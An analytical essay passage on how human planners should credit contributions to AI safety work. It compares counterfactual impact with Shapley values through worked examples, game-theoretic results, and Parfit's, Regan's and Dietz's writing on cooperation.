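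Planners may want power more than they realise. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that humans may have evolved to start revolutions, sincerely believing they are better than the corrupt people in charge, and then to become corrupt themselves, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If so, feeling righteous about taking power is weak evidence that taking it would help anyone else. Yudkowsky proposed a flat rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe. He defended it on consequentialist grounds, arguing that the rule works out better for people who can't trust their own judgement about power.

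This explanation for a bias addresses power more directly than the others do, but it rests on a story about evolution for which the essay offers little evidence. The rule also forbids cheating, which doesn't settle whether to accept a job that an employer has freely offered. Yudkowsky saw that the correction could go too far. He imagined creatures with the opposite fault, who exaggerated the harm their own gains did to others and would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. Similarly, Tetlock found that forecasters became underconfident when their training warned them only about overconfidence. A planner who habitually discounts every influential job will sometimes turn down a useful one that then goes to someone worse.

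Even a planner with no preference among the plans would tend to overrate the one that scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The top option often ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. In their simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, although the chosen option is worth zero.

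The disappointment shrinks when the options truly differ. With true values one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler's original paper put the average disappointment in that case at 0.22, but their 2007 correction raised it to 0.54. The disappointment also grows with the number of options, reaching about twice the standard deviation with 30 equally good ones, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

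None of this mentions power. The curse inflates whichever plan wins, and it most helps the kind of plan whose estimates are least reliable. The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed, which they described as "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate toward the average for plans of its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is shakier. In a simple case the weight to put on the estimate is:

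Weight = 1 / [1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²]

The rest of the weight goes on the average. Suppose plans for gaining control and plans for cooperation are both worth 0.1 points on average, with a spread of 0.1 in their true values. The errors in the estimates have a spread of 0.2 for control plans, because those estimates depend on the chance of a rare success, and 0.05 for cooperative plans. The estimates then get weights of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. A control plan estimated at 0.5 points falls to 0.18, and a cooperative plan estimated at 0.25 falls to 0.22, so the cooperative plan ranks first.

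That result depends on control plans varying no more in true value than cooperative ones. If they varied four times as much, both kinds of plan would deserve the same weight and the control plan would stay ahead. Some indirect work, such as trying to change public attitudes, is also very hard to estimate and would need the same heavy discount. But if Vendrov's account of how planners think is right, the curse could still favour power. If a search for short, decisive stories turns up 30 ways to gain control and three ways to cooperate, all equally good and equally uncertain, the best-looking control plan will be overrated by about 2 standard deviations and the best-looking cooperative plan by 0.85.

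Overlooking harms to shared trust favors seeking power more directly. Suppose plan C requires secrecy, and 50 other groups become slightly less willing to share what they know as a result. If each group's caution adds 0.002 points of risk, the total is 0.1 points, twice what was left of plan C's value after the race. Each group's caution would be too small for the planner to notice, so the filter that hid two-thirds of plan I's benefits would hide all of this harm. Both omissions favor plans whose benefits come from one decision and whose harms fall on many people, and a bid for sole control usually fits that description. An open bid for a board seat may not, since the people affected can object beforehand. Cooperative plans can also damage trust, for example when respected researchers lend their names to a weak standard.

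### If there is no fact about what would have happened

All these errors seem to be about what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that, for long-term consequences, there is usually no fact about this. Suppose you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. Hájek thinks it is false that the next coin toss would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub, and equally false that it would have landed tails, because it might have done either. The same applies to which children people would later have conceived, and so to most of later history.

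Even if every event follows strictly from earlier ones, "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify the millisecond at which you would have arrived, and a difference that small could change who is born. You couldn't have chosen the millisecond anyway. On this view, W has no single value, so the problem goes beyond our ignorance of it.

Hájek aims the argument at the view that the right act is the one that would have the best consequences, but he thinks it affects any moral theory that gives long-term consequences some weight. A surgeon who cares mainly about being charitable still has to ask whether an operation will help the patient. Planners can't avoid the problem by switching from counterfactual impact to Shapley values, because those require a value for every possible group of participants. Ten participants form 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and at most one of them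 ever exists. Only a rule that ignores consequences, such as an absolute ban on lying to gain control, avoids the problem completely.

Hájek proposes comparing averages weighted by probability instead of asking what would happen. He imagines a psychopath who rigs a doomsday device to destroy the world if a coin lands heads. The coin might land tails, so it isn't true that billions of people would die if he did this, but a one-in-two chance of it is enough to condemn him. Comparisons of averages can also be reliable when the averages themselves are unknown. If you drop balls through a board full of pegs, you can't predict where any one ball will land, but moving the starting point left moves the whole heap left. The one-line defence still works after this repair, because the average of W is the same for every option and so cancels.

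However, the repair works better for some plans than for others. If the estimate for each of Plan I's 30 effects is typically wrong by half, and the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out and the total will typically be wrong by only about 9%. Plan C depends mostly on one estimate, its chance of success. If that chance is 0.5% or 1.5% instead of 1%, the plan's value after the harm from failed attempts is about −0.05 or +0.15, so the planner can't be sure that it does more good than harm.

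Plan I loses much of this advantage if its errors are linked. If companies ignore outside pressure, as Vendrov's reader expected, most of the plan's 30 efforts would fail together and its value might be 0.03. A planner who can't rule that out has to treat plan I as worth anything from 0.03 to 0.3, and plan C as worth anything from −0.05 to 0.15. These ranges overlap, and Hájek accepts that in such cases there may be no answer, even by the planner's own standards, to which option is better. If the planner still feels certain that plan C is better, that certainty comes from something other than the estimates.

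## Does sharing credit by Shapley value favour cooperation over control?

Manheim and Sempere both proposed replacing counterfactual impact with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from working together. A planner who scored plans this way would get less credit for being indispensable and more for work that others could also have done. This weakens the pull toward control, but only up to a point. It also creates a new problem, because people who count their share of a result can join a project that already has enough people.

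### Averaging over every order

What a participant adds to a project usually depends on who has already joined, which is why the Shapley value averages over every order of joining:

Shapley value of i = sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of participants, |S| is the number in group S, and v(S) is the value S could achieve on its own. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

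For example, a project worth 1 might need a funder and one researcher. If one funder and two equally good researchers, A and B, are available, the three can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Funder adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Funder, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, funder, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, funder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, funder, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, funder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
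| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The reference entry *Shapley value* works through the same game with gloves. Two players each have a right-hand glove, a third has the only left-hand glove, and only a pair is worth anything.

Counterfactual impact is what a participant adds when joining last. By that measure, the funder scores 1 and each researcher scores 0, because either researcher could replace the other. In Manheim's vaccine example, the first team to join adds 50 percentage points to the chance of a vaccine, the second adds 25 and the third adds 12.5. Each team's Shapley value is therefore the average of the three, about 29.2 points.

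The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four conditions. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Symmetry requires equal shares for any two participants who would add the same amount to every group. The null-player condition gives nothing to someone who adds nothing to any group. Additivity requires a participant's share in two projects taken together to equal the sum of their shares in each. Sempere described additivity as indifference to the order in which people join. The null-player condition doesn't follow from the other three, although Sempere suggested that it does. Splitting every result equally among everyone satisfies those three but gives a full share to a bystander.

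The Shapley value differs most from counterfactual impact when several people could each have done the whole job. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of half of calculus. Sempere applied the same reasoning to harm, using GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI at first withheld in 2019. Suppose ten people each make a copy and release it, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway. Each person's Shapley value is a loss of 1 million units, which seems a much better way to assign blame.

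### Alice, Bob and the joint project

Sempere's main example has two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of value, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The joint project needs both donors, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15 if they fund it, compared with 10 if they fund separate projects. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one. Sempere concluded that the donors would produce a total of 15 units if they maximised counterfactual impact, and 20 if they maximised Shapley value.

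The first half of that conclusion is too strong. The table gives the total value for each pair of choices, assuming that paying only half the price of the joint project buys nothing.

| | Bob funds the joint project | Bob funds his own |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds her own | 10 | 20 |

If Alice expects Bob to fund the joint project, the total is 15 if she joins him and 10 if she funds her own project, so she joins. If she expects him to fund his own, she does better by funding hers. Funding the joint project (a total of 15) and funding separate projects (a total of 20) are therefore both stable, and which one the donors reach depends on what they expect of each other. With Shapley scores, only funding separate projects is stable, because either donor could leave the joint project and raise their own score from 7.5 to 10.

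*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, an essay defending counterfactual reasoning, discusses a similar case in which four rescuers can save 100 people if they all work together, or 50 each if they work alone. The essay argues that such apparent counterexamples disappear once people work out the counterfactuals carefully. Careful reasoning does show that rescuers who are already working alone wouldn't switch to the joint rescue. But it doesn't help if all four have already set out together, because if only one left to work alone, 50 people would be saved instead of 100.

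The donors could reach a better outcome by talking, provided that they compare totals rather than their own counterfactual scores. If they both move to separate projects, the total rises from 15 to 20, but each donor's score falls from 15 to 10. Alice's score falls because Bob's move raises her baseline, the total without her, from 0 to 10, so the baseline doesn't cancel when she compares the two outcomes. If the donors are trying to maximise their scores, they will refuse an improvement that both of them should want.

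Shapley scoring can also lead to worse outcomes. If Bob has already paid for the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice lowers the total from 15 to 10 by leaving. In the discussion of his essay, Manheim agreed that Shapley values apply only among people whose decisions are still "live". Once Bob's payment is fixed, Alice is the only live participant, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

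People who maximise their Shapley value can break up a worthwhile joint project, even when everyone involved is still free to choose whether to take part. Suppose a treaty worth 100 units needs all of its 40 signatories. Each country's share is 2.5, so a country that could do something else worth 3 would leave and destroy the treaty. A country that maximised counterfactual impact would stay, because leaving would mean a net loss of 97 units. Critics accuse counterfactual reasoning of undervaluing work that succeeds only if many people join, but in this case the Shapley value gives each participant less reason to take part than counterfactual impact does.

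### Too many people on the best project

Sempere also claimed that, in general, people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together get the most value per dollar. The informal proof treats every dollar as a separate agent and assumes that the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar get their money first. But a dollar's Shapley value is an average, so it can stay high after a project has all the money it can use.

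Suppose project X is worth 10 and project Y is worth 4, and each needs only one worker. There are two workers, and the first is already on X.

| Second worker's choice | Counterfactual score | Shapley score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first worker on X | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Do Y | 4 | 4 | 14 |

The second worker gets a higher Shapley score by joining X, where a second worker adds nothing. Someone maximising counterfactual impact would do Y instead and raise the total to 14. The first worker has no reason to leave X under either rule. Shapley scoring fails in this way whenever Y is worth less than half as much as X. With more workers, the waste can be larger. Suppose ten people can choose between one project worth 10 and nine worth 0.9 each. All ten will join the big project for a share of 1 each, producing 10 in total, when they could have produced 18.1 by taking one project each.

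A reader of Manheim's essay found the same problem in the vaccine example. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 units and each team costs 2. One team has a 50% chance of success, worth 4, for a net gain of 2. Two teams also produce a net gain of 2, but three produce only 1. With three teams, each team's Shapley value after its cost is 1/3, which is better than nothing, so all three go ahead. Another reader answered that a real team would compare this share with the other uses of its money. That would keep a third team out only if its best alternative were worth more than 1/3. A team with an alternative worth 0.2 would still join, although joining lowers the total by 1.

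However, giving credit for redundant work can sometimes help by leading a better-qualified person to move to work that nobody is doing. Suppose a senior researcher can do X, worth 10, or Y, worth 9, while a junior researcher can do only X or a small task worth 1. The senior researcher is doing X and the junior researcher is doing the small task, for a total of 11. Neither can raise the total by moving alone, so if both maximise counterfactual impact, they will stay where they are. If they maximise their Shapley scores instead, the junior researcher joins X to get a share of 5. The senior researcher's share also falls to 5, so the senior researcher moves to Y and the total rises to 19.

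### What the theorems guarantee

Engineers face this problem whenever they design scores for machines that act separately, such as the routers that Wolpert and Tumer studied. They look for arrangements in which no participant can raise its own score by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call Nash equilibria. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a system that uses counterfactual scores "factored", meaning that a participant can't raise its own score by lowering the total. The best possible arrangement is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, though worse ones may be too, as with Alice and Bob.

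If a rule must divide each project's value exactly among the people working on it, use only local information, and work for systems of any size, it cannot guarantee that the best arrangement is stable. Marden and Wierman proved an early version of this result in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (2009) and stated the conditions more fully in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (2013). In the X and Y example, the best arrangement has one worker on each project, but the worker on Y will leave it for a half-share of X.

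The same research also gives a reason to prefer the Shapley value among rules that divide the whole result. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) shows that any such rule that always leaves at least one stable arrangement is equivalent to a form of Shapley value, possibly one that gives some participants extra weight or priority. People who want to divide the whole result and guarantee a stable arrangement therefore have little choice of rule, and must accept that the best arrangement may not be stable.

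Under both counterfactual and Shapley scores, every stable arrangement achieves at least half of the best possible total if returns diminish, so that each extra participant adds less than the one before, and extra participants never do harm. This follows from a theorem that Adrian Vetta proved in 2002. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) restates the theorem's two conditions on scores. Each participant's score must be at least the amount the total would fall if that participant dropped out, and the scores together must not exceed the total. Counterfactual and Shapley scores both meet these conditions when returns diminish. The ten workers crowded onto one project achieve 55% of the best possible total, and the two researchers stuck in the wrong jobs achieve 58%.

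*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) calculates more exact limits for interchangeable participants. In one test, ten vehicles choose among eleven targets of different importance, and a vehicle acting alone has an 80% chance of success. The paper also runs 100,000 random cases to see how close the results come to the theoretical worst case.

| Scoring rule | Guaranteed share of the best total | Worst result in the random cases |
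|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Shapley | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Rule designed for the best guarantee | 68.8% | 80.2% |

The two rules in this dispute are almost level, and a third beats both.

These guarantees fail when participants' efforts reinforce each other. Suppose ten people work on a project worth 100, and nine of them would achieve only 81. Another project would be worth just under 10 with one person on it and just under 1,000 with all ten. Each person's Shapley share of the current project is 10, slightly more than they would get by switching alone, so nobody switches and the group achieves about a tenth of what it could. Counterfactual scoring does worse, because it credits each person with the 19 they add to the current project. They would stay even if the other project were worth 19 with one person and 1,900 with all ten.

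When participants' efforts reinforce each other, no scoring rule of this type has a better worst case than the Shapley value, according to Paccagnan and Marden. But its guarantee is weak, and *Distributed control and game design* (2019) calls such guarantees very poor. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) finds the same limit for any pattern of who can observe whom, so letting participants see more of what the others are doing doesn't improve the guarantee. One example from indirect safety work is a standard that protects nobody until most companies adopt it. Changing how each participant counts credit will do little to get such a standard started.

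Letting people change their choices together works much better. *Efficiency and the Redistribution of Welfare* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnovic, 2011) considers arrangements that are stable even when whole groups can change their choices at once. Any such arrangement achieves at least half of the best possible total if everyone's score is at least what they add to the total and more participation never does harm. Counterfactual scores always meet the first condition. Shapley scores may not when efforts reinforce each other, as in the ten-person project, where each person gets 10 but adds 19. A stable arrangement can still fall short of the best total. Alice and Bob's 15 is stable in this sense under counterfactual scoring, because changing their choices together would lower both their scores.

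The two scores also differ as a basis for paying people. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar et al., 2026) studies an organisation that pays outside contributors from a fixed budget without knowing their costs. If it pays in proportion to Shapley value, there may be no stable set of contributors, meaning one that nobody wants to join or leave. If it pays in proportion to counterfactual contribution, a stable set always exists, provided returns diminish and each contributor's cost is below the budget. When no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, any such set achieves at least 47% of the best result the budget could buy. No fixed payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than 50%.

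### Bottlenecks still pay

In the project with one funder and two researchers, Shapley scoring lowers the funder's score from 1 to 2/3 and gives each researcher 1/6. The funder still gets four times as much as either researcher, again because nobody else has the money. If a second funder becomes available, all four people have a Shapley value of 1/4. The first funder's score therefore falls by 5/12, whereas their counterfactual score would fall by 1. Like the funder who refused to recruit a backup, a funder who cared about their own score would still have a reason to keep the second funder out, though a weaker one.

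A single funder gets more of the credit when more researchers could do the same work. With n interchangeable researchers, the funder adds the whole value in every order except those in which the funder comes first, so the funder's share is n/(n + 1). Sempere applied this to an organisation hiring for a post. With one applicant the organisation gets half the credit, with three it gets 75%, and with six it gets about 86%, leaving 2.4% for each applicant. (The essay gives these last figures for seven applicants, but they fit six.) Training more researchers, a typical form of indirect safety work, would therefore raise the funder's share and lower that of every existing researcher.

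Sempere also calculated how competition affects a large foundation's share. Suppose 500 projects seek funding, and each is worth 1% less than the one ranked above it. If the foundation can fund 250 projects and ten smaller ones can fund 20 each, its share of the total impact is about 8%. If it can fund 450 and has no competitors, its share is 50%. The total impact is the same in both cases. By this measure, a foundation gains a lot from becoming the only funder, even if no additional project gets funded.

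Shapley values give less credit than counterfactual scoring does for influencing how others spend their money. In an example that Sempere took from an earlier discussion, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. Measured in bed nets, the counterfactual impact is $1.2 million for the malaria charity and $400,000 for the Gates Foundation, a total of $1.6 million for $1.4 million of nets. The Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to the $1.4 million spent. The charity still gets credit for influencing the Gates Foundation, but the amount falls from $200,000 to $100,000.

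In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed using the Shapley value to measure power in committees. In their index, a group of voters that can pass a motion is worth 1 and any other group is worth 0. A voter's power is the fraction of arrival orders in which that voter turns a losing group into a winning one. Suppose a company has three shareholders with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The largest shareholder needs one of the others, and the other two can't pass a motion even together. This is the funder's game again, so the index gives the largest shareholder 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, even though one of them has 49 votes and the other has 1.

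Vetoes count heavily in this index. On the UN Security Council, most resolutions need nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block them. The index gives those five about 98% of the power between them. It treats every order as equally likely, so it measures only formal power and ignores alliances and persuasion. But when a decision either passes or fails, maximising your Shapley value means maximising a standard measure of your own voting power, so a safety researcher who wanted a high score would look for a seat with a veto.

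Ownership can have the same effect. In 1990, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore used the Shapley value to explain who should own the assets that people work with. They assumed that people first decide how much effort to invest, then bargain over the proceeds and each get their Shapley share. Suppose a researcher could use a particular computing cluster to develop a method worth 30 to a company, at a personal cost of 12. If an outsider owns the cluster, three parties have to agree and each gets 10, so the researcher doesn't do the work. If the researcher owns it, only two parties have to agree, so the researcher gets 15 and does the work.

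Hart and Moore concluded that someone who is indispensable to an asset should own it, because others could do little with the asset without that person. This is a reasonable argument for control, since the method would not exist otherwise. But a researcher who maximised Shapley value would want the cluster even when owning it achieved nothing. If the method cost only 8 to develop, the researcher would do the work whoever owned the cluster, and taking over the cluster would only raise the researcher's share from 10 to 15.

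### Who counts as one participant

All these shares depend on whom we count as a separate participant, which the formula does not specify. The funder and the two researchers can be grouped in several ways without any change in what they do.

| How to count the participants | Funding side | Research side |
|---|---|---|
| One funder and two researchers | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One funder and one research team | 1/2 | 1/2 |
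| Two funding departments, which must both agree, and two researchers | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The researchers gain credit by forming a team, because neither can then replace the other. The funder gains credit by splitting into two departments that each have a veto. A planner could make a favoured organisation look important by choosing the grouping that gives it the most credit, much as planners can choose a convenient baseline when calculating counterfactual impact.

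In an example from Sempere with larger numbers, a small Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and the rate rises to 35%. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share of the extra 500,000 vaccinations is half, or 250,000, at a cost of $0.40 each. If ten government bodies are all necessary and each counts separately, the charity's share is one-eleventh, or about 45,000, at $2.20 each. Its cost per vaccination is more than five times as high, though it has done nothing differently. The charity still looks cheaper than the government under both groupings, but regrouping might reverse a closer comparison. Indirect safety work often has its effect through many other people, so it is especially likely to lose credit when someone lists the participants in more detail.

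A detailed list also makes the calculation much longer. Thirty participants can form more than a billion groups, and Marden and Wierman warn that the computation can be prohibitive in large systems. Randomly sampling some of the orders in which participants could join gives an approximate answer much faster, but someone still has to estimate what each sampled group would have achieved.

### Scoring people or choosing acts

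The Shapley scores in the Alice and Bob case and in the X and Y case divide each project's value among the people who work on it. The formula can also start from what each person could achieve alone, whichever task they end up doing. With two people it then becomes:

Your share = what you could achieve alone + half of [what you achieve together − the sum of what each could achieve alone]

Either worker could do X alone, which is worth 10. If both do X, each gets a share of 10 + (10 − 20)/2 = 5. If one does Y instead, each gets a share of 10 + (14 − 20)/2 = 7. The second worker therefore moves to Y, which ends the crowding at X.

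The advantage in the Alice and Bob case disappears too. Each donor could achieve 10 alone, so each gets a share of 7.5 from the joint project. If Alice leaves while Bob stays, the total falls to 10 and her share falls to 5, so she stays, just as she would if she were maximising counterfactual impact. If the solo figures are fixed, a person's share rises only when the total rises. Maximising the share therefore leads to the same choices as maximising the total, so the planner doesn't need to calculate shares.

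A commenter on Manheim's essay had raised a similar objection. Everyone's Shapley values add up to the total value, so anyone who wants to maximise that sum can estimate the total directly. Anyone who instead maximises only their own Shapley value will sometimes make the outcome worse. On this view, Shapley values might still help a funder use people's track records to decide whom to support next.

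Manheim worried about how planners predict what other people will do. For example, Manheim thought GiveWell treated two other large funders, the Global Fund and PMI, as adversaries when it looked at whether they would give less because of its donations. Large funders adjust to each other year after year, so none can reason as if it always moved last. An accurate counterfactual estimate would allow for that, but it is more promising for groups with shared goals to talk to each other and choose a joint plan, as the commenters recommended.

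Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" for the choice and edited the essay. But he did not accept that better counterfactuals were enough, since telling people to predict correctly doesn't tell them how to cooperate. He turned to the philosophical literature on cooperation, including cooperative utilitarianism, under which people should work out their part in the best joint plan with whoever else is willing to cooperate.

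## What does one person contribute when success needs many?

The cooperative utilitarianism that interested Manheim comes from a philosophical debate that began long before anyone applied it to AI and concerns results that no one can achieve alone. When a safety standard works only because most companies adopt it, it is unclear whether each of them achieved the whole result, a fraction of it or nothing, and the answer affects whether any company should join.

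### Why equal shares mislead

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Derek Parfit (1984) argued against crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. A flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to go. You could join them, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. The four would save the miners without you, so if you join them, the ten die and no additional miners are saved. But dividing the hundred lives equally among five rescuers gives you a share of 20, which makes joining look better than saving ten.

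Dividing credit equally leads to the opposite mistake when only three others can help. The 100 miners now die unless you join, but you could save 50 people elsewhere instead. Your share of the rescue would be 25 lives, so leaving looks better, even though 50 more people would die.

| | Your equal share if you join | Lives you could save alone | Total saved if you join | Total saved if you leave |
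|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four others can help | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Three others can help | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

We could try to fix the shares by also counting how your arrival changes everyone else's. When four others can help, your arrival cuts each of their shares from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20, which cancels your own share. When only three others can help, your arrival raises each of their shares from 0 to 25, which adds 75 to your own 25. The resulting scores, 0 and 100, lead to the right choice in both cases, but they are now measures of counterfactual impact. As with Manheim's vaccine teams, they don't add up to the total, since four rescuers who together save a hundred lives score 100 each. Parfit saw no objection to this, because each rescuer does save a hundred people with the help of the others. Shapley shares, which would also be 20 and 25, would mislead the rescuers just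 as equal shares do.

### Acts that make no difference alone

Parfit next rejected the assumption that only the effects of a single act can make it right or wrong. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot makes the outcome worse, given the other, so each gunman has a counterfactual impact of zero. Parfit argued that both act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm. An act can also be right as part of a set that together does good. On this view, the ten people who each release a dangerous model can't excuse themselves on the grounds that the other nine released one too.

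The principle needs a limit, since without one we could add anyone to a group that causes harm. If the gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire did nothing wrong. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Even this doesn't always pick out one group. If five people stand on the platform when four would be enough, the miners would have died if any two had stayed away, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group. Parfit added that someone who believes a group is already large enough has no moral reason to join it, so his view doesn't imply that people should always take part in good causes.

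A few years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) decided that his appeal to sets of acts had been a mistake. If the gunmen had agreed to shoot, each had acted harmfully by agreeing, because that made the other's shot more likely. If they had no agreement but each was unsure whether the other would shoot, holding fire might have saved a life. In the hardest case, each gunman was certain that the other would shoot whatever he did, and Parfit looked to their motives to decide whether they deserved blame. Most real decisions involve influence or doubt, so counterfactual reasoning can handle more of these cases than it first seems.

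### How two people can both be right and still do badly

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan studied the kind of trap that kept Alice and Bob in their joint project. In his example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each choose whether to push a button, and neither can affect what the other does. The table shows the value of each result.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
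| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if neither pushes, each has picked the best option available, because pushing alone would have cut the total from 6 to 0. But together they produce 4 units less than if both had pushed.

Suppose everyone follows the rule that each person should produce the best consequences they can. Regan thought philosophers had confused whether these people can reach the best joint result with whether they are certain to. They can reach it, because if Whiff and Poof both push, each has again done the best thing given the other's choice. But the same example shows that they aren't certain to. A rule that tells everyone to play their part in the ideal pattern has the opposite weakness. It works if both people follow it, but if Whiff follows it and Poof doesn't, the result is 0.

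Regan wanted a theory that would produce the best possible result however many people followed it. Under his answer, cooperative utilitarianism, each person identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences, then does their part in the group's best plan, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Poof is willing, the best plan is for both Whiff and Poof to push, but if Poof isn't, Whiff is a group of one and should not push. Regan found much the same idea in an article by Roy Harrod, who held that people should check whether a practice is worth following when only the conscientious will follow it. Someone who wants companies to adopt a safety standard would therefore ask which companies are willing and whether the standard would be worth having if only they adopted it.

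There is a risk of circularity here, since Poof may be willing only if Whiff is, and Whiff only if Poof is. Regan argued that the theory survives this difficulty, but he admitted that it has a defect and that he was more interested in theory than in practice. In his draft, Parfit complained that Regan's theory was extremely complicated and still could not fully explain how people manage to cooperate. He thought it was enough for each person to predict what the other will do. If Whiff thinks that Poof will push with probability p, the choice is between:

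Push: 10 × p

Don't push: 6 × (1 − p)

Pushing is better for Whiff whenever p, the probability that Poof pushes, is above 6/16, or 37.5%. Even if Whiff treats Poof's choice as a coin toss, pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3. Both can also see that 10 is the best result, so the obvious thing is for each to expect the other to push.

Predicting each other's choices fails if both people have reason to be pessimistic. Parfit imagined a believable joker who tells each of them that the other won't push, so they settle for 6. He blamed the joker for this outcome, not the theory. The claim that AI companies will never cooperate could have the same effect if enough people repeated it, though it might be true, unlike the joker's story.

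Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, shows how good advice could undermine a cause that needs many people. Henry, a young altruist, learns from a careers organisation that political reform would be immensely valuable but needs far more people than are likely to join. It advises him to earn money and give it to charity instead. He then realises that his most capable friends have received the same advice. The reform was unlikely mainly because people like them weren't going to work for it, so the prediction helped make itself true.

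An adviser could avoid this by counting the effect of its advice on everyone who follows it. That would still be counterfactual reasoning, applied to the adviser's act instead of Henry's. If an adviser persuades 500 researchers that a campaign will fail for lack of support, each researcher may be right to stay away, but the adviser may have caused the failure. Hayward thinks this solution doesn't address the underlying problem, because Henry and his friends could all have reached the same conclusion without an adviser. But Hayward doesn't conclude that Henry should simply pursue politics, since doing so for the sake of what everyone could achieve together is best only if enough others do the same, and Henry can't be sure they will.

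### Does the group have an obligation of its own?

In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019), the philosopher Alexander Dietz turned Regan's problem into a criticism of effective altruism. In his example, two donors can each lift one person out of poverty by giving to GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers cash to very poor people. If both instead gave to a group that lobbies against immigration restrictions, the group would succeed and lift millions out of poverty. If only one did, the gift would achieve nothing. If both choose GiveDirectly, each has done the most good they can, given the other's choice. Dietz argues that effective altruism's advice to individuals is correct but incomplete. The donors also have an obligation as a group to do the most good they can together, and they have failed to meet it.

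It is hard to explain how a group's obligation bears on its members. *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons* (Jedenheim Edling, 2019) discusses a rescue example from Dietz's earlier work, in which a million lives are at risk and two people must each choose between A and B. If both choose A, they save 100 people. If both choose B, they save everyone. If they choose differently, everyone dies. The group plainly has a strong reason for both to choose B. Suppose each member inherits a thousandth of that reason. A thousandth of a million lives is 1,000, which outweighs the 100 lives that depend on choosing A when the other person does. You would then have to choose B even if you knew that your partner was choosing A, and the 100 people you could have saved would die. Making the inherited fraction smaller doesn't solve the problem, because the same result follows if enough lives are at stake.

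Dietz therefore holds that you inherit the group's reason only if the group will carry out the plan once you do your part. This gives the right answer in the rescue, but so does counterfactual reasoning. Jedenheim Edling found a further problem in the case of the two gunmen. If your partner is going to shoot, holding your fire completes a pair of acts that is worse than neither of you shooting. Dietz's principle therefore gives you a reason against holding your fire, which is absurd even if your reason against shooting cancels it out.

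It isn't clear how the group's obligation could change what anyone does if it leaves individual obligations as they were. Dietz answers with team reasoning, an idea from economics and decision theory. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the best joint plan and then does their part because it is their part. Dietz recommends a cautious version, in which people consider whether the others are likely to do their parts and never knowingly choose an act that does less good. In Regan's case, a cautious team reasoner starts from the plan worth 10 and abandons it only on evidence that the other person won't push. Someone who starts by predicting the other person's behaviour needs evidence before trying for 10. The two may make the same choice, but they are likely to differ when evidence is scarce, as it often is at the start of a campaign.

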